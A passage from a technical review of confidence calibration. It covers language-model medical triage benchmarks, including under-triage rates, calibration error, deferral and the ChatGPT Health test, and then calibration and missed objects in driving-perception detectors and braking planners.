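| gpt-oss-20B | 53.1% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53.0% | 0.16 |
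| Qwen3-14B | 47.1% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.0% | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 44.0% | 0.37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.3% | 0.52 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 40.5% | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 | 37.3% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.7% | 0.30 |

These rates do not apply to an ordinary hospital, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately included many severe cases. Nearly 48% of the 4,041 visits are at level 1 or 2, so a program that put every patient at level 3 would under-triage that share. If the tested visits have the same mix, three of the eleven models under-triaged a larger share. The models were scored against the level that staff recorded at triage, not against what later happened to the patient. Staff sometimes record the wrong level, and they could see the patient, whereas the models had only a transcript.

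Zhu and colleagues then looked at severe under-triage, where a model chose level 4 or 5 for a patient recorded at level 1 or 2. For most models that made at least ten of these errors, average confidence was about as high on the errors as on correct answers, or higher. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, both from mid-2026, were less confident on severe errors than on correct answers. MedGemma never chose level 4 or 5, so it made no severe errors, although it under-triaged two patients in five.

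Comparing averages this way tests ranking, not calibration. The overconfident program in the earlier ten-patient example would pass, since its confidence averages 0.80 on right answers and 0.68 on wrong ones. If a program fails the test, deferring only its low-confidence cases to a nurse will catch few of the severe errors.

Some of the under-triage may come from the decision rule rather than the scores. Picking the level with the highest score treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose a model gives 45% to level 4, 15% to level 3 and 40% to level 2. The rule assigns level 4, which is a severe error if the patient belongs at level 2, even though 40% is far above any sensible threshold for a possible emergency. The benchmark counts the top score as confidence, but the combined score for levels 1 and 2 is more useful for safety.

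### How good calibration can hide missed emergencies

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on CARE-Bench, a benchmark that reveals a patient's information in stages. At each stage, the options are to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, routine professional care or urgent care. The main test had 135 decision points from 62 cases. One of the models, TypeSafe AI's Jev, returns probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of text. The other four are general-purpose language models, which wrote their probabilities in their replies with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum.

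For comparison, You and colleagues included a forecast that ignores the patient and always gives each of the four options a probability equal to its frequency in a separate set of cases.

| Forecast | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Urgent cases recognised (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 0.241 | 0.632 | 26 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 57.0% | 0.133 | 0.630 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.6% | 0.203 | 0.667 | 25 |
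| Jev | 53.3% | 0.226 | 0.610 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.9% | 0.317 | 0.793 | 24 |
| Same forecast for everyone | 35.6% | 0.009 | 0.730 | 0 |

The constant forecast has by far the lowest calibration error, and it is useless. It gives routine care a probability of 36.5% at every decision point, and routine care was the right answer at 35.6% of them. The gap of 0.9 percentage points is its entire ECE. Since routine care always has the highest probability, the forecast sends all 26 urgent cases there. The Brier score exposes most of the problem, with four of the five models beating the constant forecast. (This version adds up the squared errors for all four options, so its values run higher than those in the ten-patient example.)

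ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the table does not show which models were overconfident. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest of the five, must have been overconfident in at least some of its answers. If it had been underconfident throughout, its average confidence would have been its accuracy (48.9%) minus its ECE (31.7%), or about 17%, but the top score among four options cannot be below 25%.

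The same five models did much better on 453 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The models had the full conversation and chose between emergency care, emergency care under certain conditions, and no emergency. ECE ranged from 0.069 to 0.136, and each model recognised at least 94% of the emergencies. The poor calibration on CARE-Bench is therefore partly due to the task. Both benchmarks are public, and nobody knows whether the models saw them in training.

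A real model can resemble the constant forecast. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audited seven openly available models of the same type as Jev, along with two ordinary language models. The triage test used 300 synthetic patient notes, 100 each for immediate care (ESI 1), urgent care (ESI 2–3) and non-urgent care (ESI 4–5). On the question "Does the patient require immediate care?", the smallest model, Laya-421M, had an ECE of only 0.025. It achieved this by answering no for 85% of the notes, and it missed two thirds of the patients who did need immediate care. Answering no every time would have been right for 200 of the 300 notes.

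Five larger models given the same test had ECEs between 0.149 and 0.333. They identified all of the most urgent patients, so their errors were false alarms. They also answered yes for 72–100% of the urgent group, which the answer key counted as not needing immediate care. Many people would also answer yes for this group, since a patient with a suspected heart attack needs care at once even if resuscitation isn't necessary.

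Delaunay then changed the question to ask whether the patient needed "immediate life-saving resuscitation (ESI Level 1)" as opposed to urgent or non-urgent care. The false alarms in the urgent group disappeared, accuracy rose by 15 to 25 points and ECE fell to between 0.061 and 0.113. However, if the models still raised no false alarms in the non-urgent group, as under the old wording, all the remaining errors were missed patients from the most urgent group. That would be between 10 and 49 of the hundred, depending on the model, whereas the models missed none with the vaguer question.

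When the models instead chose among the three urgency groups, those with at least 4 billion parameters were right 97–100% of the time and mildly underconfident. Clef-27B classified all 300 notes correctly with an average confidence of about 93%, which gives an ECE of 0.073. An ordinary language model, Gemma 4 8B, had an ECE of 0.003 on this question and 0.333 on the original yes-or-no question about the same notes. Sending the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions in one request also changed 15% of one model's multiple-choice answers across 900 inputs, a third of which were triage notes. A hospital therefore needs to measure calibration with the exact questions it will use.

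### When information is missing

A model that recommends care before it has enough information is acting as if it had enough, whatever confidence score it attaches to the advice. At 37 of the 135 decision points in CARE-Bench, the right action was to ask for more information. GPT-5.6 Sol did so at ten of them, GPT-5.6 Luna at four, Jev and DeepSeek Flash at three each, and Gemini 2.5 Flash at none. Models answering in free text had done somewhat better in the benchmark's original tests, asking for clarification in 33.5% of the cases that needed it (You et al.).

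For Jev, You et al. also tried asking separately whether the information was sufficient to recommend care. The table compares this with the four-way question. For two of the rows, they used other cases to set the threshold, allowing questions at no more than 10% of the points where none was needed.

| Rule for asking (Jev, 135 points) | Needed questions asked (of 37) | Needless questions (of 98) | Advice given too early |
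|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way question, highest score wins | 3 | 1 | 34 of 131 |
| Four-way question, tuned threshold | 17 | 16 | 20 of 102 |
| Separate question, tuned threshold | 26 | 15 | 11 of 94 |
| Separate question, 50% threshold | 36 | 54 | 1 of 45 |

The decision rule again explains part of the failure. Jev's four-way scores contained enough information to find 17 of the 37 points, but "ask" rarely had the highest score. At the 50% threshold, the separate question caught 36 of the points, but it also led to a further question in two thirds of the decisions.

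The best rule depends on how bad premature advice is compared with a needless question. Compared with the tuned threshold, the 50% threshold for the separate question avoids 10 cases of premature advice but adds 39 needless questions, so it is better if premature advice is more than 3.9 times as bad as a needless question. Asking in every case would prevent the one remaining case of premature advice but add 44 more needless questions, so it is better only if premature advice is more than 44 times as bad.

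The separate question has its own weaknesses. Rewording it changed 15 of the 135 answers, and the new wording led to 34 needed questions and 40 needless ones. The probabilities were no more accurate than a constant guess. Their Brier score was 0.212, compared with 0.199 for the guess, a difference within the margin of error. You et al. tried this remedy only on Jev, so it may not work as well for the other four models.

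EHR2Dial-Triage suggests how much information a model misses when it stops questioning a patient early. In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues let the eleven models question the simulated patient for up to ten rounds. Each model had obtained about 19% of the facts the patient could have provided after two rounds, and about 53% after six. By the tenth round, the models had obtained between 58% and 68%, with GPT-5.6 at 66% and Claude Fable 5 at 64%. The best performers tended to mix specific questions about symptoms with open-ended ones. The experiment did not test whether the models could tell when they had enough information.

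*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) used 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams to study missing information. The models tested are older, and the newest is GPT-5 from August 2025. On the unaltered questions, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, with 82.8% accuracy and 80.9% average confidence. GPT-4o was overconfident, with 78.4% accuracy and 90.9% confidence, and the small open model Mistral-7B was much more so, with 49.8% accuracy and 98.7% confidence.

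Adding warnings that clinical details might be incomplete changed no model's average confidence by more than about four points. Tahermazandarani and colleagues regard this as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But the warnings removed no information from the questions, and accuracy hardly changed, so a calibrated model had little reason to lower its confidence.

The second test replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option for only 19% of the questions, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. Yet GPT-5 may be the safer of the two in a system that uses confidence to decide which answers a person checks. Its average confidence fell to 69%, and only 18.6% of its answers were both wrong and above 80% confidence, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. If a person checked every answer below 80% confidence, fewer than half as many errors would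 go unchecked with GPT-5 as with GPT-4o.

This test is also an imperfect stand-in for an incomplete medical history, because removing an answer option takes no information away from the case. A model can still work out from the text that none of the remaining diagnoses or treatments is right, so rejecting "insufficient information" is not entirely wrong. The result shows that models will choose from a list even when none of its diagnoses or treatments is right, which is a danger for triage software that offers a fixed menu of actions. CARE-Bench is closer to the case of a patient who hasn't yet mentioned the important symptom.

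### A local breakdown behind a cautious average

Conflicting information may be harder for a model to handle than missing information. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 synthetic cases in which a patient had either probable Alzheimer-type dementia or cognitive problems caused by depression. The task is diagnosis rather than triage, but its design makes it possible to see where confidence fails. The evidence varied in strength and was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Each case appeared in three prompt formats, for 135 trials. One diagnosis was correct in 108 trials, and the evidence was too balanced to decide in the other 27.

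The main model was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025. It was right in 93.5% of the trials that had a correct answer, with an average confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident overall. But it was overconfident for patients with moderate evidence of dementia and some conflicting signs of depression, where its accuracy was 44% and its average confidence was 73%. Five of its seven errors were in this group, and the other two were in patients with moderate evidence of dementia and missing information.

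Nazzal's regression analysis suggests why. Missing information in the case history lowered the model's confidence by about 5 points, after controlling for the strength of the evidence, but conflicting findings had no measurable effect.

Raising every confidence score by 15 points would make average confidence match average accuracy, but it would widen the gap between the two in the conflicting dementia cases from 28 points to 43. As described earlier, one adjustment can't repair distortions that differ between groups. The evidence here is thin, because the group consists of nine trials based on only three cases. Newer models may not share the fault. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same benchmark, with an average confidence of 79%, so it was underconfident and the cases were too easy to show where it might fail.

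### What recalibration and deferral gained

Where the distortion is more uniform, recalibration is easy and effective. Delaunay tried temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. For Tev1-4B, one of the underconfident models on the three-way triage question, Platt scaling reduced ECE from 0.108 to 0.013. Platt scaling changes only the model's probabilities, so it leaves no case undecided.

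The benefit of recalibration for patients was probably small, however. Tev1-4B made six errors in 300 notes, and its raw confidence scores already ranked them below nearly all its correct answers. A nurse who reviewed the least confident cases would have found the errors without recalibration. Recalibration would help mainly if the hospital used a fixed threshold, such as a 2% risk, that depends on accurate probabilities.

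A fixed threshold also requires confidence to be calculated the same way every time. Ollama, the software Delaunay used to run the models, returns a "confidence" that it calculates from the probabilities. For probabilities of 89.6%, 6.1% and 4.3%, version 0.40.13 would report a confidence of 0.632 and version 0.40.16 would report 0.844. If a hospital sent every case below 0.8 to a nurse, the nurse would no longer see this patient after the update, even though the model and its probabilities were the same.

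*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) combined recalibration with deferral to decide which lung nodules are likely to be malignant. A language model receives a sentence listing the nodule's size, location and features such as margin and texture, as rated by radiologists, and outputs a confidence. It does not receive the scan. Platt scaling turns that confidence into a probability of cancer. If the probability is between 22% and 78%, the system passes the case to a neural network trained on the images; otherwise it uses the language model's answer.

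On 955 nodules, the raw confidence was too high, and Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 0.085 to 0.042. The system deferred 23.5% of the cases, or about 224 nodules. Its overall accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 83.0% for the best language model alone (about 37 fewer correct answers) and 85.1% for the image network alone (about 17 fewer). The image network alone still ranked the nodules slightly better than the system did, with an AUROC of 0.933 compared with 0.920.

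It is doubtful how much of this gain comes from calibration, because moving the thresholds on the raw scores would have had the same effect, as with the doubled log-odds. The chosen thresholds also treat a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally serious. The system classes a nodule with a 20% probability of cancer as confidently benign and does not refer it, which would be dangerous even if the 20% were perfectly calibrated.

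Deferred cases go to a second AI model, so the system decides every case and no person checks the 13.1% of answers that remain wrong. The test was also easier than practice would be. Islam and colleagues left out nodules that radiologists had given a middle rating for malignancy, which are the cases where deferral should matter most. The reference answers also come from radiologists' ratings, which gives an advantage to a system that reads radiologists' descriptions.

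Islam and colleagues offer a certificate for the combined system, in the form of an upper limit on its true error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of test cases,

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of test cases. Their test sets had about 191 nodules each. For 95% certainty, the added margin is 8.9 percentage points, so a measured error of 13.1% certifies only that the true error is below about 22%. Reducing the margin to one point would take some 15,000 nodules. The certificate counts missed cancers and false alarms together, and it assumes that nobody used the test cases to choose the threshold. Islam and colleagues chose a common threshold from pooled predictions that included those cases, so the guarantee does not strictly hold.

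They also prove that if the predicted probabilities are close to each patient's true risk, deferral works almost as well as it could. A low ECE, which they take as a sign that this condition holds, is not reliable evidence of it. The constant forecast on CARE-Bench had an ECE of 0.009 even though it gave the same probabilities to patients who needed urgent care and patients who could stay at home. The halved ECE in ConfTriage is therefore weaker evidence for its deferral rule than the measured gain in accuracy.

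## Benchmark measurements of confidence in driving perception

Driving benchmarks run a detector on recorded camera images or laser scans and compare its boxes with objects that people marked by hand. Most measure whether the confidence scores on those boxes are accurate. For a car, it often matters more whether the road between the boxes is empty, and an ordinary detector gives no score for that. Recent tests show that engineers can correct much of the error in the box scores, even in bad weather, but this does not help detect the objects that the detector missed.

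### The probability that a stretch of road is empty

In *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) attribute the lack of a score for empty road to how object detectors are trained. Everything outside the labelled boxes counts as background, and the detectors are never trained to estimate the probability that a whole area is free. They argue that a system which takes "no object" to mean "safe" is often overconfident.

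One workaround is to use a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, and multiply the probabilities that each pixel is road. Suppose a patch of road has 1,000 pixels and the network gives each a 99.9% probability of being road. The product is only 37%, even if the road is plainly empty. Multiplying treats errors in different pixels as independent, but a car that covers one pixel nearly always covers its neighbours too. Assuming independence therefore understates the probability that the patch is empty, although the same assumption overstates confidence that the road is clear when applied to a run of empty frames.

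Riedlinger and colleagues use a tool from spatial statistics instead, the marked Poisson point process. Similar models describe how stars or cases of a disease scatter over an area. The method has four steps:

1. Each object becomes a point at the centre of its box, with a "mark" that records the box's width, height and category.
2. A neural network reads the image and gives every pixel an intensity, λ, which is the density of object centres to expect there. The process is "conditional" because λ depends on the image.
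3. Adding up λ over a region A gives Λ(A), the expected number of object centres in the region.
4. The probability that the region contains no centre is exp(−Λ(A)).

If the expected number of centres in the car's path is 0.05, the probability that the path is free is 95.1%. To raise that probability to 99.999%, the expected number has to fall to about 0.00001.

The training loss for the centres is Λ(whole image) − Σ log λ(centre), summed over the real objects. The first term penalises intensity anywhere in the image, and the second rewards it at the objects' centres. If one in twenty of the patches that look alike to the network contains a centre, the loss is lowest when the network predicts an expected 0.05 centres in each such patch, so training pushes its predictions towards the observed frequency.

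A region can contain part of an object, such as the back half of a lorry, without containing its centre. A second version of the method therefore estimates the probability that no box touches the region. For every pixel outside the region, it calculates the probability that a box centred there would extend into the region, given the predicted width and height and their typical error. It weights each probability by the intensity at that pixel, adds up the results and applies the same exponential.

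To test calibration, Riedlinger and colleagues drew 50 random patches in each of 500 street images from Cityscapes, a dataset from German cities. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for patches of 1,000 pixels, with three networks.

| Network | Segmentation, pixels multiplied | Point process, no centre in patch | Point process, no box touches patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.225 | 0.003 | 0.084 |
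| HRNet | 0.144 | 0.002 | 0.105 |
| SegFormer | 0.059 | 0.002 | 0.074 |

The errors of 0.002 and 0.003 are weak evidence of good calibration. Few small patches contain an object's centre, so a constant forecast would also score well, as it did on the triage benchmark CARE-Bench. A plot for DeepLabv3+ gives better evidence, with confidence and observed frequency staying close over the whole range, despite some error in the middle. The same plot shows that the segmentation version was underconfident throughout. Its task was also harder, because a patch counted as drivable only if every pixel was road.

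Riedlinger and colleagues multiplied the scores for the absence of objects in the same way for two ordinary detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, and both had an ECE of 0.99. A patch of 1,000 pixels covers about a two-thousandth of the image, and most such patches are empty, so an error that large almost certainly means that the product was close to zero for empty patches. This extreme underconfidence comes from the multiplication. A car that treats the absence of boxes as a clear road is instead overconfident that the road is clear.

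The last column matters most for driving, and its errors are about 30 to 55 times those in the column before it. If a car should drive on only when its path is at least 99.999% likely to be clear, an average error of 7 to 10 percentage points is far too large. The model also accounts only for ambiguity in familiar scenes, and Riedlinger and colleagues note that other methods would have to estimate uncertainty about unfamiliar ones. It is also somewhat worse at detecting objects than the two ordinary detectors. Its mean average precision (mAP), a standard score that combines missed objects and false boxes over all thresholds, was 49–55%, compared with their 57–59%.

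### How to measure the calibration of boxes

The usual measure for the boxes themselves compares their average confidence with their precision, the share of boxes that match a real object. A box normally counts as a match if its overlap with the object's box is at least 0.5, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

This average can hide large errors that depend on where a box is. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) showed on a collection of everyday photographs that calibration varies with a box's position and size, so boxes with equal scores need different corrections. If boxes with a score of 0.7 were right 90% of the time in the middle of the image and 50% of the time at the edges, with equally many in each place, their average accuracy would match the score exactly. The score would still be too high for a phantom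 pedestrian at the kerb and too low for a real car straight ahead.

The usual measure also ignores how well a box fits. In 2023 Oksuz, Joy and Dokania proposed that confidence equal precision multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes. If 80% of the boxes are correct and the correct ones have an average overlap of 0.75, confidence should be 60%. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (2024), Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues dropped the minimum overlap of 0.5 and proposed that confidence equal the overlap, with false boxes counting as zero.

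Kuzucu and colleagues also found that common test protocols can reverse the ranking of detectors. Most papers measured calibration on boxes scoring at least 0.30 but accuracy on the hundred highest-scoring boxes in each image, however low their scores, although no car uses both sets at once. Of five detectors, RS R-CNN had the worst calibration with a cut-off of 0.30 and the best with 0.70. Cal-DETR, a training method designed to improve calibration, did better than simple temperature scaling at 0.30 but worse at every other cut-off they compared.

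Earlier comparisons put simple corrections of confidence scores at a disadvantage by fitting them on images from a dataset other than the detector's own. Kuzucu and colleagues tested isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an observed rate that never falls as the score rises. One detector had a calibration error of 12.8% before correction. Fitting isotonic regression on another photo collection raised the error to 14.2%, while fitting it on images from the detector's own dataset cut it to 1.3%. A carmaker that buys a detector and corrects its scores using images from a different dataset could therefore make the scores worse.

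### Correcting the score in unfamiliar conditions

Engineers often have few labelled images of the conditions in which a car most needs good confidence scores. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested how well corrections fitted on normal data work on corrupted sensor data, using their camera-based and lidar-based 3D object detectors. They also trained and corrected the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore. The table gives the calibration error in percent, averaged over object categories and over cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.60.

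| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted | Camera, Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 | 10.1 |
| Isotonic, one for all categories | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 | – |
| Isotonic, one per category | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Isotonic per category, adjusted for familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

Correcting each category separately kept much of its benefit on corrupted data, although the remaining error was more than twice as high as on normal data. A single correction for all categories hardly helped the camera detector once the data changed. The last row shows the method that Beemelmanns and colleagues propose, which adjusts the correction according to how closely the network's internal representation of a candidate object resembles those of objects it detected correctly in training. The gain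 over ordinary isotonic regression was small on corrupted data and larger on the Singapore data.

Recalibration does not make a detector find more objects. Suppose ten people are in a foggy street and a detector draws four boxes, each with a score of 0.9, and three of the boxes are correct. Recalibration lowers the scores to 0.75, which matches the share of boxes that are correct, but seven people still have no box.

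Kuzucu and colleagues measured the same effect on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds computer-generated fog to clear images. Isotonic regression reduced one detector's calibration error in fog from 18.5% to 10.0%. They also computed a detection error that combines misses, false alarms and poorly fitting boxes. Fog had raised this error from 57.2% to 69.4%, and recalibration left it almost unchanged at 69.5%.

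Good precision is not enough either, because a detector can have it and still miss most objects. Taylor and colleagues cite a test by Oksuz, Joy and Dokania in which a detector was run on an unfamiliar driving dataset. Only 13.2% of the boxes it drew were false, but it missed 58.1% of the objects, even though a box needed an overlap of only 0.1 with an object to count as a match.

### Thresholds that change with the weather

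Taylor and colleagues, whose single threshold had missed too many objects in fog, also chose a separate one for each kind of weather. They used conformal risk control, a statistical method for keeping an error rate within a budget. It takes labelled images from the same conditions and picks the highest threshold for which

(n × average miss rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget,

where n is the number of images. With a budget of 20% and 128 foggy images, the average miss rate on those images can be at most 19.4%. On average, new images from the same conditions will then stay within the budget.

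The method worked on DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. Separate thresholds kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4% in every kind of weather, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes, a threshold set on clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night. Bringing misses back within the 20% limit produced far more false alarms than in bad weather, between 43 and 117 per image.

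Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even when the detector kept every box scoring above 0.001, so no threshold could limit missed objects to 10%. The car also has to identify the weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably detect fog.

Taylor and colleagues therefore propose a rule that needs no weather label. The user decides how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss, and a second model estimates the probability that each box marks a real object. If the user accepts ten false alarms, the rule keeps every box with a probability of at least 1/11, or 9.1%, which is the decision threshold derived earlier from the harms of the two errors. With the trade-off fixed, using separate thresholds for each kind of weather changed the weighted total of misses and false alarms by no more than 3%. Under this rule,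 weather matters only if it changes the probability that a box with a given score is real.

This did change in fog, where 17% of the DAWN boxes near the 9.1% threshold were real. The estimated probabilities were therefore too low, and the rule discarded boxes it should have kept. In effect, it treated a miss as about five times as bad as a false alarm instead of ten times. The model's ECE on BDD100K, only 0.11 percentage points, did not reveal the problem. The model was underconfident about the boxes, but for a planner the result is the same as overconfidence that the road is clear. Taylor and colleagues have not yet carried out the full evaluation they plan.

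### Which errors change the plan

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) proposes planning-aware precision, which counts errors according to the danger they pose. Simply counting misses and false alarms gives an error about a parked car two streets away the same weight as an error about a car in the lane ahead. The metric leaves out objects hidden behind others and compares the corners of bounding boxes instead of their centres. It also rejects any detection that places an object's nearest surface more than 0.5 metres too far away, because the planner could then stop the car too late.

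To test whether this tracks driving quality, Tanaka and colleagues shifted the true positions of objects in nuPlan, a dataset for testing planners, 0.6 metres closer or farther away. They then ran a planner on the altered scenes in simulation. A higher plan score is better.

| Objects moved | mAP | Planning-aware precision | Plan score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.928 |
| Within 20 m, closer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
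| Within 20 m, farther | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Beyond 20 m, closer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Beyond 20 m, farther | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

The case for the new measure is strong for nearby objects. Ordinary mAP was the same whether these objects were placed too close or too far away, but the plan got worse only when they were placed too far away. Placing them too close slightly improved the score because the planner left more room.

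The new measure worked less well beyond 20 metres, where shifting objects lowered it to 25.0 but hardly changed the plan. This is probably because the 0.6-metre shift just exceeds the 0.5-metre limit, so nearly every shifted object counted as a failure at any distance. This makes the measure's ranking of real detectors hard to interpret. It places CenterPoint (mAP 56.3) above BEVFusion (mAP 68.4), but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from distant errors that would not affect the car.

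*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) uses the planner to select which parts of an image to examine more closely. A detector that needs little computation first scans a shrunken image, and a braking controller uses the resulting boxes to choose whether to keep speed, slow down or brake hard. The software then inserts an imaginary vehicle at many positions on the road, one at a time, and records where it would change the controller's choice. A better detector examines those parts of the image at higher resolution, along with any boxes that led to the current action. If the action changes, the process repeats, up to three times.

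At 50 km/h, a car must decelerate at 1.2 m/s² to stop for a stationary vehicle 80 metres ahead, the limit of the controller's range. The controller slows the car when the required deceleration exceeds 1.0 m/s², so while the car is keeping its speed, an unseen stationary vehicle anywhere in those 80 metres would change the action. Once the car is slowing down, only a vehicle within about 28 metres would change the action, because hard braking starts at 3.5 m/s². The method does not need an estimate of how likely the unseen vehicle is. A planner could in principle combine it with a probability that the space is empty, and require high confidence only where an object would change the action.

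Pham Cong and colleagues tested the method on three driving datasets. It recovered 41%, 51% and 75% of the objects that required braking and that the lightweight detector had missed. These were 85–97% of the ones the better detector could find by searching the whole image. The method recovered only 24–45% of the missed pedestrians and cyclists, since the detector can fail to recognise an object even when the method searches the right place.

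The table shows the effect on braking, averaged over the three datasets. An episode is an unbroken run of frames in which the car needs to brake, or in which the software brakes.

| Perception | Needed braking episodes caught | Braking episodes that were needless |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap detector, shrunken image | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| Better detector, whole image | 67.9% | 44.9% |
| Guided by the planner | 64.8% | 36.0% |

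The planner-guided method had the least needless braking, but it also caught the fewest episodes that needed braking. Part of that loss depended on the thresholds. When Pham Cong and colleagues tuned them separately for each system, the guided method missed 80 episodes in all and the better detector missed 89, with no significant difference in needless braking.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, the guided method takes exactly the action that the better detector would take after searching the whole image. Real images meet these conditions only approximately, and the two agreed on 97.5–98.7% of frames. The guided method reduces computation, since it processed about a quarter as many pixels. Its agreement with the better detector is weaker evidence of safety, because that detector itself missed almost a third of the needed braking.

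*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (Bao, Min and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of judging actions by calibrating the set of permitted actions directly. The usual approach predicts a range of positions for each obstacle and allows only paths that are safe for every position in the range. This can rule out good paths, since a path may be safe even when the prediction is wrong. The paper's method calculates how far the set of paths would have had to shrink in each past case to leave only safe ones, then shrinks the set in new cases by a high quantile of those amounts. With a target of 95%, the whole set is safe in at least 95% of new cases on average, provided they come from the same conditions as the past cases. Taylor and colleagues point out that persistent bad weather breaks this condition for guarantees of this kind.

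### From false alarms to false braking

Catching more hazards means more needless braking, but the number of false boxes is a poor guide to how much more. Most of the 117 false alarms in a night image would lie outside the car's path and have no effect, but a single one that persists in the lane ahead can stop the car. The cheap detector in the braking table caught more of the episodes in which braking was needed than either alternative, yet about three in four of its braking episodes were needless. A carmaker could not release such a system, and a driver would probably switch it off.

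Recorded datasets can't show the consequences of a braking decision, such as a rear-end collision or a pedestrian stepping back, because the next frame is the same whether or not the software brakes. Labeling errors also distort the scores. If the people who labeled the images overlooked an object, braking for it counts as a false alarm and not braking counts as correct.

In a simulator, the car's actions affect what happens next. Pham Cong and colleagues tested their method, without some of its learned components, on 155 braking routes in the CARLA driving simulator, running each route three times. The car braked hard needlessly 3.07 times per run with their method, compared with 3.97 with the better detector and 4.25 with the weaker one. Preventable collisions happened in 0.4% of runs with their method and 1.1% with the better detector.

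Those percentages correspond to about two and five collisions in 465 runs each, too few to establish a difference. Even if 465 independent runs produced no collisions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 155, at 95% confidence, and three runs of the same route are not fully independent. The routes are also braking tests, so a rate per run does not measure collisions per kilometre of ordinary driving. Pham Cong and colleagues say that their results describe the quality of braking decisions, not driving safety.

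## Controlled experiments on triage advice and on human supervision

Controlled experiments can include the person who reads the advice or watches the road, whom benchmark scores leave out. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the wording of a question or whether the advice is right. Because the participants work on written cases or in simulators, these experiments show how decisions go wrong, but not how many patients or road users are harmed.

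### What the ChatGPT Health figure rests on

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test that Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results. Each of these 60 cases had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as lack of insurance made it hard to get care. This produced 960 responses.

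The chatbot had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians on the research team had independently set the correct levels using clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. Half the vignettes had a single correct level, and the other half were borderline cases in which either of two neighbouring levels counted as correct.

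The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies comes from 64 responses to two scenarios, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies. The table shows how many responses under-triaged the patient.

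| Scenario | With objective data | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Aortic dissection (tear in the main artery) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, and in all 33 the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The error rate over all six scenarios is 33 of 192, or 17%. These rates depend heavily on which scenarios the researchers chose, so neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general. The researchers ran the later tests on January 27, more than two weeks after the first ones, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

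The 16 variants add less evidence than their number suggests. One reviewer pointed out that changing the patient's race or insurance hardly affected most answers, so the study did not amount to 960 separate tests of the chatbot. For emergencies, the main test is closer to two observations than to 64. It supports a narrower conclusion, which Ramaswamy and colleagues also draw, that the chatbot recognised emergencies with unmistakable signs but could fail when the danger lay in how the illness was developing.

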